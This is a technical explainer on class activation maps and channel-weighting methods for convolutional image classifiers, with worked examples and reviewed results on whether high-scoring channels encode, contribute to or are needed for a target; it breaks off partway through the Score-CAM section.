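# Class activation maps and channel scores as a way to find the filters that encode a target

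## Filters, channels and what it means to encode a target

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a family of methods for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. Given a picture and a label, a CAM method produces a heatmap, a coarse overlay that is bright where the evidence for the label lies. To build the heatmap, the method assigns each of the network's internal channels a number that depends on the label. Some researchers also use these numbers to choose which channels to prune or edit, assuming that the channels with the highest numbers encode a class, an attribute or an object. This use assumes much more than the first, because a heatmap only has to mark roughly the right part of the picture, while anyone who deletes channels needs to be right about what each one does.

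### From a picture to a score

A convolutional neural network is a stack of layers that turns a picture into one score per class. The picture enters as grids of numbers. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. Each filter has a height, a width and a depth, and the depth equals the number of grids the layer receives. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour photograph has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. A later layer may receive 512 grids, in which case a 3 by 3 filter has 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 weights and draws on every grid the previous layer produced.

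The layer slides each filter across its input. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath them, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the operation in nearly this form:

$$A^k_{ij} = \max(w_k \cdot x_{ij} + b_k,\ 0)$$

Here $w_k$ holds the weights of filter k, $b_k$ is its bias, and $x_{ij}$ is the input patch at row i and column j. For example, a 3×3 filter on a single grey input might have no bias and the weights −1, 0, 1 in every row. The sum is 3 on a patch that is dark (0) in its left and middle columns and bright (1) in its right column, and 0 on an evenly lit patch, so the filter detects edges where dark changes to bright from left to right.

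The grid of results is the filter's feature map, $A^k$, and the output that carries it is a channel. Each filter produces one channel, so a layer with 512 filters passes 512 channels to the next layer. Many papers call a channel a "unit" or a "neuron". Feature maps usually get smaller in deeper layers, while the patterns that activate a channel become more complex, from edges and textures towards parts of objects.

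A classification network has to turn its final feature maps into category scores. Lin and colleagues proposed doing this with global average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean. For example, a 2 by 2 map with the values 0, 2, 4 and 2 becomes the number 2. In their design, the last layer has one map per category, and the mean of that map is the category's score. Nobody would need to search that layer for the "cat" filter, because the architecture assigns it.

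Most classifiers work differently. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which introduced CAM, used networks with 1,024 channels in the last convolutional layer. It added a layer after the pooling with a learned weight for every pair of channel and class, so every channel can contribute to every class score. If a channel has a mean of 2 on a photograph and its weight for "cow" is 1.5, it adds 3 to the cow score. That product is the channel's contribution, and the cow score is the sum of all the contributions because the paper sets the bias to zero at this stage.

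A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Scores of 8 for cow, 6 for horse and 1 for boat give cow a probability of about 0.88. If only the horse score changes, dropping to 4, the probability of cow rises to 0.98, although the evidence for a cow is the same. This is a good reason to study a target through its score before the softmax, which this report calls the "target score" from here on.

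CAM methods also rely on the gradient, the rate at which the target score changes when one value inside the network changes slightly. If one of the four values in the 2 by 2 map rises by 0.01, the mean rises by 0.0025. With a weight of 1.5, the cow score then rises by 0.00375, so the gradient at that position is 0.00375 / 0.01 = 0.375. The gradient means the same thing in a network with more layers between the map and the score, but calculating it takes more steps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to derive a weight for each channel in networks that lack the pooling layer.

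To make the heatmap, the method multiplies each feature map by its channel's weight, adds the weighted maps together position by position, and stretches the result to the size of the picture. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph of a domed building for which the "dome" heatmap covers the round upper part and the "palace" heatmap covers the flat part below. Both heatmaps use the same feature maps with different weights.

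### Which filters carry the target?

The original CAM paper already used class weights to find filters as well as to draw heatmaps. Zhou and colleagues ranked the channels of the last layer by their weight for a class, looked at the image regions that activated the top channels most, and called these channels "class-specific units". For the Lakeland terrier, a breed of dog, the top channels responded to dog faces and body fur. For "living room", they responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces. This suggests asking more generally which filters in a trained network encode a given target.

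Some people look for the filters that encode a target because they want to delete that target from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The target might be a facial attribute that the model's operator may no longer use. Others want to compress a model to run on a small device, and must find out which filters the remaining classes don't need.

A third group suspects that the network has learned the wrong cue. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from that source but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the search results were men, while 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, a retrained model reached 90% on a more balanced test.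 Heatmaps were enough here because the researchers repaired the data. Repairing the network itself would have required finding the filters behind the hairstyle cue, which is harder.

### Four claims about a channel

The phrase "carries the target" is vague. It can mean that a channel responds to the target, that it contributes to the target's score, that the network cannot produce that score without it, or that it encodes the target. Some of these claims can be true of a channel while others are false.

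A hypothetical network learned to recognise animals from photographs in which most of the cows stand on pasture. Channel 7 in its last layer has a mean value of 2 when the picture contains grass and 0 when it doesn't. A researcher runs the network on 100 photographs, 50 of which show a cow. Grass appears in 45 of the cow photographs and 5 of the others.

Channel 7 responds to cows, with an average activation of 1.8 on the cow pictures and 0.2 on the rest. It also contributes to the cow score. Its weight for "cow" is 1.5, and on a typical pasture photograph it contributes 3 points to a cow score of 10. On a photograph of a cow in a barn it contributes nothing, although its weight is still 1.5. The contribution depends on the picture as well as the weight, which is fixed for each connection between a channel and a class.

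To find out whether the network needs channel 7, the researcher sets it to zero on the pasture photograph. The cow score falls from 10 to 7. The score for the runner-up, "horse", also falls, from 6 to 4, because horses stand on grass too. The answer is still "cow", so the network can do without channel 7 on this picture. Because only a weighted sum follows the last layer, the cow score falls by exactly the channel's contribution, and the channel is needed only if the remaining channels no longer give "cow" the highest score. In earlier layers, removing a channel can change the score by much more or much less than its contribution suggests, because later layers recombine the channels. A filter can also be needed without being specific to the target. An edge filter near the input, for example, may be indispensable for the scores of all classes, including "cow".

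Such gaps occur in real networks. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes an earlier finding that removing a channel selective for one class lowers accuracy on specific classes, but not always on that class.

That leaves encoding. Channel 7 has its full value on an empty meadow and is at zero for the cow in the barn, so it encodes grass. Neuroscientists face the same confusion when they ask what a brain response represents, and Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use a very similar case. If red apples tend to be ripe and green ones unripe, a neural response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. Their remedy is to measure how much a response reveals about a feature, and then to measure it again with the rival feature held fixed:

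$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)} \qquad \text{conditional sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r \mid n)}{H(s \mid n)}$$

The feature of interest is s, the response is r and the rival feature is n. H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable, and I is mutual information, the part of that uncertainty removed by knowing another variable. In the 100 photographs, the uncertainty about whether there is a cow is 1 bit. Knowing the value of channel 7 reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the channel's sensitivity to cows is 0.53. But the channel's value is constant among pictures with grass and constant among pictures without it, so its conditional sensitivity to cows, given whether there is grass, is zero. A researcher who had not labelled the grass could calculate only the first sensitivity, which would make the channel appear to be informative about cows in its own right.

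### Information and use

Researchers disagree about whether "encodes" should also require that the network uses the information. In *Use and usability*, a review of philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find that some fields call any internal state a representation if it carries information, while others require that the information be in a usable format or that the system use it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets strict conditions: the activations must correlate with the property, the model must use this information for its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Under the last condition, channel 7's value of 2 on an empty meadow would be a false alarm if the channel encoded cows, but correct if it encoded grass.

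For the filter question, the weaker sense is more practical. In this sense, a channel encodes a target if it carries information about the target itself, beyond what it carries about the things that usually appear with it. Whether the network uses that information is a separate question, which belongs to the claims about contribution and need, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Baker and colleagues mention that a simple classifier can read an object's pose from the middle layers of convolutional networks trained only to name objects. They stress that this cannot show that the network itself uses the information. Unused information may still be a problem for somebody who wants to remove a target from a model, but it probably isn't for somebody looking for a wrongly learned cue.

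A target may also be encoded across many filters rather than a short list. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested how many filters it takes to recognise a concept in the image classifier AlexNet, using more than 60,000 images annotated for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the channels of a layer, kept the filters with the largest weights, and trained a new classifier on those alone. In the last convolutional layer, performance levelled off at about 50 filters for most kinds of concept, and at around 15 for scenes. These counts show how many filters a separately trained classifier needs to recognise a concept. AlexNet itself may rely on fewer filters, or on different ones.

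Fong and Vedaldi also found that many filters help to encode several concepts. Those concepts can be quite unrelated. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that channel 1660 of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflower. The two classes activate it through fairly different patterns of channels in the preceding layer (a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same pattern), so the overlap doesn't come from a visual likeness, as it might with two breeds of dog. Removing channel 1660 to stop the network from recognizing digital clocks would probably also make it somewhat worse at recognizing cauliflower. The problem also occurs outside convolutional networks. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows a unit in DINOv2, a transformer-based vision model,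 whose most activating images have no evident connection with one another.

### What a CAM weight measures

Zhou and colleagues call a channel's weight its "importance" for the class, which could mean any of the four claims. Selvaraju and colleagues are more exact, calling their weight a "partial linearization" of the network above the chosen layer. This means approximating everything between the feature maps and the score by a straight line with the network's slope at the given image. The weight therefore measures a channel's local effect, or how much the target score would change if the channel's activation changed slightly.

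In the pooled networks of the original CAM paper, the class score is linear in each channel's mean, so the weight times the mean gives the channel's contribution exactly. In other networks, the gradient can be misleading. Suppose the cow score rises by 3 as a channel goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. On a picture where the channel is at 2, the gradient is zero, and so is any weight computed from it, yet setting the channel to zero would lower the cow score by 3.

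So a large weight is evidence about contribution only when combined with the channel's activation on the picture. The other three claims need separate evidence. Comparing a channel's activations on pictures with and without the target shows whether it responds to the target, and this doesn't require the weights. Removing the channel and running the network again shows whether the network depends on it. Encoding is the hardest to show, because it requires pictures that separate the target from the things that usually appear with it, such as cows in barns and meadows without cows.

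## How CAM and Grad-CAM weight each channel

CAM takes its channel weights from the network's last layer, while Grad-CAM calculates them from gradients. On the type of network that CAM requires, both methods give the same weights up to a constant factor. On other networks, only Grad-CAM works, and its weights can change from one image to the next.

### CAM

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Let $w_k^c$ be the weight between channel k and class c, and Z the number of positions in a feature map. The score for class c is then

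$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

Because the formula contains only additions and multiplications by constants, it makes no difference if the sum over the channels comes first:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The expression in brackets has one value for every position. These values form the heatmap, and their mean is the class score. Zhou and colleagues write their formulas with sums instead of means, which changes only the scale.

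Suppose that the last layer has three channels, with weights of 2, 0.5 and −1 for the target. On one picture, the feature maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the top left corner, the heatmap has the value 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 2.4. The whole heatmap is

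$$2A^1 + 0.5A^2 - A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & 2 \\ -1 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four values add up to 2.8, so their mean is 0.7, which is the score. Adding up the channels' contributions gives the same result. The maps have means of 0.1, 2 and 0.5, so the channels contribute 0.2, 1 and −0.5. Channel 1 has the largest weight, but channel 2 contributes five times as much, so ranking channels by weight can give a different order than ranking them by contribution.

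The sums can be exchanged only because the maps pass through just pooling and one linear layer to produce the score. Many classifiers, such as AlexNet and the 16-layer VGG-16, have several fully connected layers there, with a nonlinear step after each, so no single weight connects a channel with a class. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer, pooling and one linear layer, then trained the networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They also removed some earlier layers from GoogLeNet, another classifier, because its 7 by 7 maps were too coarse to locate objects well.

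Rebuilding the networks for CAM reduced their accuracy. The share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%. The rebuilding also creates a problem for finding filters, because CAM ranks the filters of the rebuilt network, not those of the original.

CAM also works for targets that the network was not trained to classify. Zhou and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the channel means and used its weights in place of $w_k^c$. They used 350 street photographs that contained text, with outdoor scenes as counterexamples, and the resulting heatmaps highlighted the text. As in *Net2Vec*, these weights show how the added classifier uses the channels, not how the original network uses them.

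### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted channel weights for networks as they are, without rebuilding or retraining. Their weight is the gradient of the target score, averaged over the positions of the feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

To calculate it, they run the picture through the network, set the gradient to 1 for the target's score and to 0 for all other classes, and work backwards to the chosen layer. One backward pass yields the gradient at every position of every channel. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero by the same operation that follows a convolution, the ReLU:

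$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

On a network that CAM works on, the gradient is $w_k^c / Z$ at every position, as in the earlier calculation for the cow score, so its average is also $w_k^c / Z$. In the example, Z is 4 and the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5, 0.125 and −0.25, each a quarter of the corresponding CAM weight. The channels keep their order, and the factor of 4 disappears when the software rescales the heatmap for display.

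The ReLU makes more of a difference. It sets the bottom row of the example to zero and leaves only the top row bright. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only what raises the score, and they argue that negative positions probably belong to other classes. When they left out the ReLU, the method failed to locate the object in 74.98% of pictures, up from 59.65%.

However, the ReLU hides much of what individual channels contribute. Channel 3 lowers the score by 0.5, but the finished heatmap doesn't show this. The ReLU can also hide positive evidence. Channel 1 adds 0.4 to the CAM heatmap in the bottom right corner, but channel 3 subtracts 1 there, so the ReLU sets the corner to zero. The channel weights keep their signs because the ReLU comes after the sum. To show the negative evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient, which produces a second heatmap of the regions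 whose removal would make the network more confident in the target.

Grad-CAM's target can be any number that the network computes in a differentiable way, not only a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues give the words of a caption and the answer to a question as examples. When they asked a network for the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap for the answer "red" covered the red lower part, and the heatmap for "yellow" covered the yellow cap. A facial attribute can also be the target if the network has an output for it. A cow classifier has no output for grass, so Grad-CAM can't weight the channels for grass unless someone adds a classifier for it.

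### Weights that depend on the picture

With more layers between the maps and the score, α is the network's slope at one picture and can be quite different at another. Suppose two more units follow the channel means. The first subtracts the mean of channel 3 from the mean of channel 2, the second does the reverse, and both replace a negative result with zero. The target score is three times the first unit's output, plus the second unit's output.

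On the example picture, channels 2 and 3 have means of 2 and 0.5. The first unit outputs 1.5, the second outputs 0, and the score is 4.5. A small rise in the mean of channel 2 raises the score by three times that amount, so with four positions per map, its α is 3/4 = 0.75. The α of channel 3 is −0.75. On another picture the two means are swapped, so the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.5. There, α is −0.25 for channel 2 and 0.25 for channel 3. Each channel counts for the target on one picture and against it on the other, and both weights are correct.

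The averaging also loses information. In a network with fully connected layers, a channel's effect can depend on where in the image it is active. If activity in the top half raises the score and activity in the bottom half lowers it by the same amount, α is zero even though the channel affects the score in both halves.

### How the authors tested Grad-CAM

The first test was the ImageNet localization task, which requires classifying the object and drawing a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept all positions where the heatmap reached at least 15% of its maximum and drew the box around the largest connected patch. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM failed on 56.51% of the pictures, compared to 57.20% for CAM. When five guesses were allowed per picture, CAM did better, failing on 45.14% compared to 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

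I would not make much of either difference, and the setup explains why.

Misclassified images count as failures in this task, and the rebuilt CAM network misclassifies more images than the original (33.40% against 30.38%). Grad-CAM's small advantage may therefore come from the better classifier rather than better heatmaps.

The pointing game tests only whether the brightest point of the heatmap lies on an object of the named class. Selvaraju and colleagues made it harder by drawing heatmaps for the network's five most likely classes, some of which weren't in the picture. A method could reject a class whose heatmap stayed below a threshold, and a correct rejection counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, and c-MWP, an earlier method that also traces a class back through the network, scored 60.30%.

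A third test compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps, which show how much the target score changes when each patch of the picture is covered. This comes closest to a test of faithfulness, because it measures how the network responds when evidence is missing. Over 2,510 pictures, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 means that both maps rank all regions in the same order. Grad-CAM did better, but the agreement is weak for both.

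The human studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmap by a finer, pixel-level map of the gradients. In one, 43 online workers saw maps for pictures with two kinds of object and had to say which kind the map showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with the fine map alone. Guessing would give 50%. In the other, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on pictures that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with the fine map alone.

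These tests all evaluate the heatmap, and very different channel weights can produce nearly the same heatmap. In the three-channel example, channel 1 has the largest weight. Changing that weight from 2 to 0 changes the top row from 2.4 and 2 to 2 and 2, while the bottom row stays negative, so the box is the same.

Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison of design choices also shows that a good localization result is poor evidence that the channel weights are right. Taking the maximum of the gradients instead of their average raised the localization error only from 59.65% to 59.96%. Taking the absolute value of every gradient, which erases the difference between evidence for and against the target, lowered the error to 58.19%. Selvaraju and colleagues note that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the task hardly tests whether a method can tell classes apart.

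### Early uses of the weights on their own

In the later journal version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues also used the weights to pick out individual channels. They sorted the channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer by α and used the names of the five highest and five lowest as a verbal explanation. The names came from *Network Dissection* (2017), in which Bau and colleagues name a channel after the annotated concept that best overlaps with its active regions. For a picture of a bookstore, the channels with the highest weights had names such as "book" and "shelf", and those with the lowest had names such as "sky", "road" and "car".

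These explanations combine two of the four claims about a channel. The name describes what the channel responds to, and α describes its local effect on the score. Neither measures how much the channel contributes to the score on the picture being explained. A sky channel is probably almost inactive in a bookstore, so it subtracts almost nothing from the score, even if its weight is very negative. Some channels also lack names. On a picture of an elevator door, the heatmap highlighted the door, but the explanation left out the word "door" because the channels that detect doors overlapped too little with the annotated doors to be named. The paper gives such examples but doesn't test whether removing the channels changes the prediction.

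*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, 2026) also starts by identifying the neurons that contribute to a prediction. It criticises an earlier method for describing whatever is most visible, and so explaining a "cat" prediction with the word "cushions".

Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, went further and used α without a heatmap to build new classifiers. The aim was to recognise animals that the network had never seen, given only a description such as "red crown, white breast". The researchers first calculated α for every channel on pictures of known species. For each species c, they collected the values in a vector $a_c$ and wrote the description as a vector of attributes, $d_c$. They then trained a matrix W to predict the first from the second by minimising

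$$1 - \frac{(W d_c) \cdot a_c}{\lVert W d_c \rVert \, \lVert a_c \rVert}$$

This quantity is zero when the predicted weights have the same pattern across the channels as the real ones, whatever their overall size. For an unknown species, W turns its description into a predicted pattern. The researchers then add an output for the species to the network and adjust that output's weights until its α values match the prediction.

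The method beat two competing methods on one dataset and lost to both on another. Each method was scored by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on known and unknown species, which is low if either accuracy is low. On 50 animal species with the VGG-16 network, the method scored 48.1%, and the better of the other two scored 38.2%. On 200 bird species with the ResNet-101 network, it scored only 27.7%, and the other two both scored 34.5%. The score also depended heavily on which layer the weights came from. On the animal species, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 gave the 48.1%, and progressively earlier layers gave 39.3% and 35.5%.

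For the filter question, a preliminary check in the 2018 paper is more informative than the classifiers. The researchers calculated α in the last convolutional layer for 10,000 pictures and compared how it ranked the channels. The average rank correlation was 0.817 between pictures of the same class and 0.076 between pictures of different classes. So the reversal in the two-unit example seems to be uncommon within a class, at least in this network. The researchers suggest this is because a network with ReLUs consists of linear pieces, each with a constant gradient, and pictures of the same class tend to fall into the same piece or a few neighbouring ones. This makes it reasonable to average α over many pictures and speak of a channel's weight for a class.

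However, a channel can have a stable weight without responding to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues calculated α for a bird species without any picture of that species. Random ImageNet photographs gave a harmonic mean of 37.0% on the birds, nearly as good as the 38.1% with pictures of known birds, and even random noise gave 30.2%. Much of α therefore seems to reflect the layers above the channel rather than the picture.

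A working classifier also does not prove that the individual weights are accurate. For species held back from training, the predicted channel ranking correlated with the real one at only 0.2 to 0.5. In a separate test, the researchers took the α values for known species, added noise ten times as large as the average value, and rebuilt the outputs with little loss of accuracy. The classifier can therefore work even when the ranking is much too unreliable for deciding which filters to delete.

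The researchers also named channels automatically. They trained a second matrix in the opposite direction, from α to attributes, gave it a vector with only one channel switched on, and took the highest-scoring attribute as that channel's name. The channels were often active on the body part in their name when the bird was correctly classified, but on some misclassified birds they were active on an area that was merely yellowish. A channel that encodes yellow could easily get the name "yellow throat" if most of the yellow birds in the training pictures have one.

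## Other channel weights, and why their rankings differ

In the three-channel example, channel 1 has the largest weight but contributes only 0.2 to the score of 0.7, while channel 2 contributes 1. Deleting channel 1 would lower the score only to 0.5, while deleting channel 2 would lower it to −0.3. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Grad-CAM's weights, mostly to get better heatmaps. Some behave like weights and others like contributions, so they can rank the same channels differently on the same picture.

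### Contributions and the first-order estimate

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) explain the difference with a simple regression, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The coefficients $w_1$ and $w_2$ describe the model as a whole, while the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ show how much each input contributed to the output for one example. In a neural network, the gradient corresponds to the coefficient, and the gradient times the activation corresponds to the product.

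Because a channel has many positions, its contribution is a sum of such products. If $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the target score at row i and column j of channel k, the contribution is

$$C_k = \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

This sum also estimates how much the score would fall if the whole channel were set to zero, which would change each activation by $-A^k_{ij}$. The estimate is first-order, meaning that it assumes the slope stays the same as at the current activations. Under that assumption, each position would lower the score by $g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$, and the whole channel would lower it by $C_k$.

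On a CAM network, the gradient does not depend on the activations, so the estimate is exact. The gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, so $C_k$ is the weight times the mean activation. For channel 2, the gradient is 0.125 and the activations add up to 8, so $C_2$ is 1. The estimate is also exact when the feature maps feed directly into one fully connected layer without pooling, although each position then has its own weight.

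In other networks, the estimate can be too high or too low. In the earlier example with two units, the score is 4.5 and rises three times as fast as the mean of channel 2, so the estimate for that channel is 3 × 2 = 6. But if channel 2 goes to zero, the second unit switches on and outputs 0.5, so the score falls by only 4. The estimate is too low when the cow score has stopped rising by the time a channel reaches 2. It is then zero, although removing the channel would lower the score by 3 points.

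To correct such errors, *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with terms based on integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value. For the flat cow score, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 1.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the correct value of 3.

### When averaging hides a channel

Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients before it uses the activations. This can hide a channel that matters a great deal. Suppose that the gradients and activations of one channel are

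$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The channel's average gradient is zero, so its Grad-CAM weight is zero and it does not affect the heatmap. Its contribution is still 1 × 3 = 3, because the negative gradient is at a position where the channel is inactive.

The reverse can also happen. If a channel's only nonzero gradient is 4 in the top right corner and its only nonzero activation is 5 in the top left, its Grad-CAM weight is 1. The heatmap gets a value of 5 in the top left corner, where the gradient is zero. The channel's contribution is zero, and if one fully connected layer follows, removing the channel would not change the target's score on this picture.

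Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM to avoid both errors. It multiplies gradient and activation at each position and only then adds up the channels:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

HiResCAM has no channel weights, because a channel can count for the target at one position and against it at another. Summing its products of gradient and activation over positions instead of channels gives one score per channel, $C_k$. Like Grad-CAM, this takes one backward pass.

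The accompanying proof covers networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. In these networks, HiResCAM's values are the terms that the network adds up to get the score, apart from the bias. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has such a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. On CAM networks, which include the standard ResNets, all gradients within a last-layer channel are equal, so they cannot cancel and both methods produce the same heatmap.

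To see how much the averaging matters in practice, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling layer and trained them on photographs of 20 kinds of object. They measured the distance between each heatmap and the terms the network added up. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the class. For HiResCAM it was zero, which the proof already guaranteed.

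They also show which channels contributed most to the two heatmaps for one picture. The top 12 of 512 channels for each heatmap made up 14 different channels in total, so the two lists had 10 in common. The averaging therefore kept most of the strongest channels for this picture, but one picture is too few to show how typical that is. The shared channels may also be ranked differently in the two lists.

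### Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) introduced Grad-CAM++ to produce heatmaps that show every object when a picture contains several of the same class. In their example, three feature maps of 80 positions each are active at 15, 4 and 2 positions, with an activation and a gradient of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives these maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the object parts that activate the maps with fewer active positions fade from the heatmap.

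Grad-CAM++ discards the negative gradients and gives each remaining one a coefficient of its own:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}) \qquad a^k_{ij} = \frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2(g^k_{ij})^2 + (g^k_{ij})^3 \sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}$$

Grad-CAM++ derives the coefficients by requiring that the weighted maps add up to the score, then differentiating that equation twice. The result contains second and third derivatives, which are zero in a network built from ReLUs and linear layers. Grad-CAM++ therefore passes the score through an exponential function, whose higher derivatives can be computed from powers of the ordinary gradient. The exponential multiplies all the weights by a common factor, which the formula above leaves out and which doesn't affect their order. The method still needs only one backward pass.

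For the three maps, the Grad-CAM++ formula gives weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer together than Grad-CAM's. This helps the heatmap but is less useful for finding filters. The maps' first-order contributions are 15, 4 and 2, so the largest map matters most to the score, and the Grad-CAM++ weights understate this difference.

On a CAM network, the coefficients have an odd consequence. Dividing the fraction by $(g^k_{ij})^2$ shows that each coefficient is $1/(2 + C_k)$, so a channel with a positive weight receives

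$$w_k = \frac{w_k^c}{2 + C_k}$$

The more a channel contributes, the more Grad-CAM++ reduces its weight. In the three-channel example, channel 1 gets 2/2.2 = 0.91 and channel 2 gets 0.5/3 = 0.17. Channel 1's weight was four times channel 2's under Grad-CAM and is now more than five times, although channel 1 contributes only a fifth as much. Multiplying each weight by the channel's mean activation gives 0.09 and 0.33, which ranks the two channels by contribution again. Channel 3 lowers the score, but because all its gradients are negative, it gets a weight of zero, the same as a channel with no effect.

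XGrad-CAM, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the negative gradients. It averages a channel's gradients too, but each position counts in proportion to its activation. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) writes the weight as

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}\, g^k_{ij}$$

In the cancellation example, all the activation is in the top left corner, so XGrad-CAM's weight is the gradient there, 1. Multiplying this weight by the summed activation, 3, removes the denominator and gives the contribution, $C_k$. This step is easy to overlook because the weight's formula already contains the activations. Without it, XGrad-CAM ranks channels by an average gradient. On a CAM network, where the gradient is the same at all positions, that average equals Grad-CAM's weight, and channel 1 still ranks first.

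The denominator can also make a weight too large where activations can be negative, as they can before a ReLU, because positive and negative activations cancel in the sum. If a channel has activations of 3 and −2.9, with gradients of 1 and 0, its contribution is 3. Its summed activation is only 0.1, so its XGrad-CAM weight is 30.

This may be why XGrad-CAM did badly in one of the tests in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025). Cai took the output of the last convolutional layer before normalization and ReLU, and rated the heatmaps with ADCC, a score that is high when a heatmap covers a small area, preserves the network's confidence after the picture is masked, and changes little when the method runs again on the masked picture. On ResNet-18, XGrad-CAM scored 62.37 and Grad-CAM scored 76.94.

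### LayerCAM

LayerCAM works like HiResCAM, except that it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\, A^k_{ij}\right)$$

LayerCAM also produces a value for each position instead of one weight per channel. Adding up a channel's values gives the part of its contribution that comes from positive gradients. For the channel in the cancellation example, this sum is 3, which is correct. But if that channel also had an activation of 3 at the position with the negative gradient, its contribution would be zero, and LayerCAM's sum would still be 3.

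Discarding negative evidence this early can make a map insensitive to the target, as Cai shows. On a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ highlighted both animals whichever one was the target. They did the same when the target was the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid that the network ranked least likely of all 1,000 classes. Grad-CAM highlighted essentially nothing for the orchid. Cai concludes that the methods with an early ReLU are good at locating objects but poor at explaining predictions. If these methods' channel values are equally insensitive to the target, a ranking based on those values would mostly find filters for prominent objects in general.

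### Methods that run the network again

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM make a change for each channel in turn and run the network to measure the effect on the target score, without using gradients.

Score-CAM, by Wang and colleagues, changes the picture. It enlarges a channel's feature map to the size of the picture, rescales its values and uses the result as a mask, so that only the regions where the channel is active remain visible. If $M^k$ is the mask and $X$ the picture, the weight is a softmax over the scores of all the masked pictures:

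$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left(y^c(X \odot M^k)\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(y^c(X \odot M^l)\right)}$$

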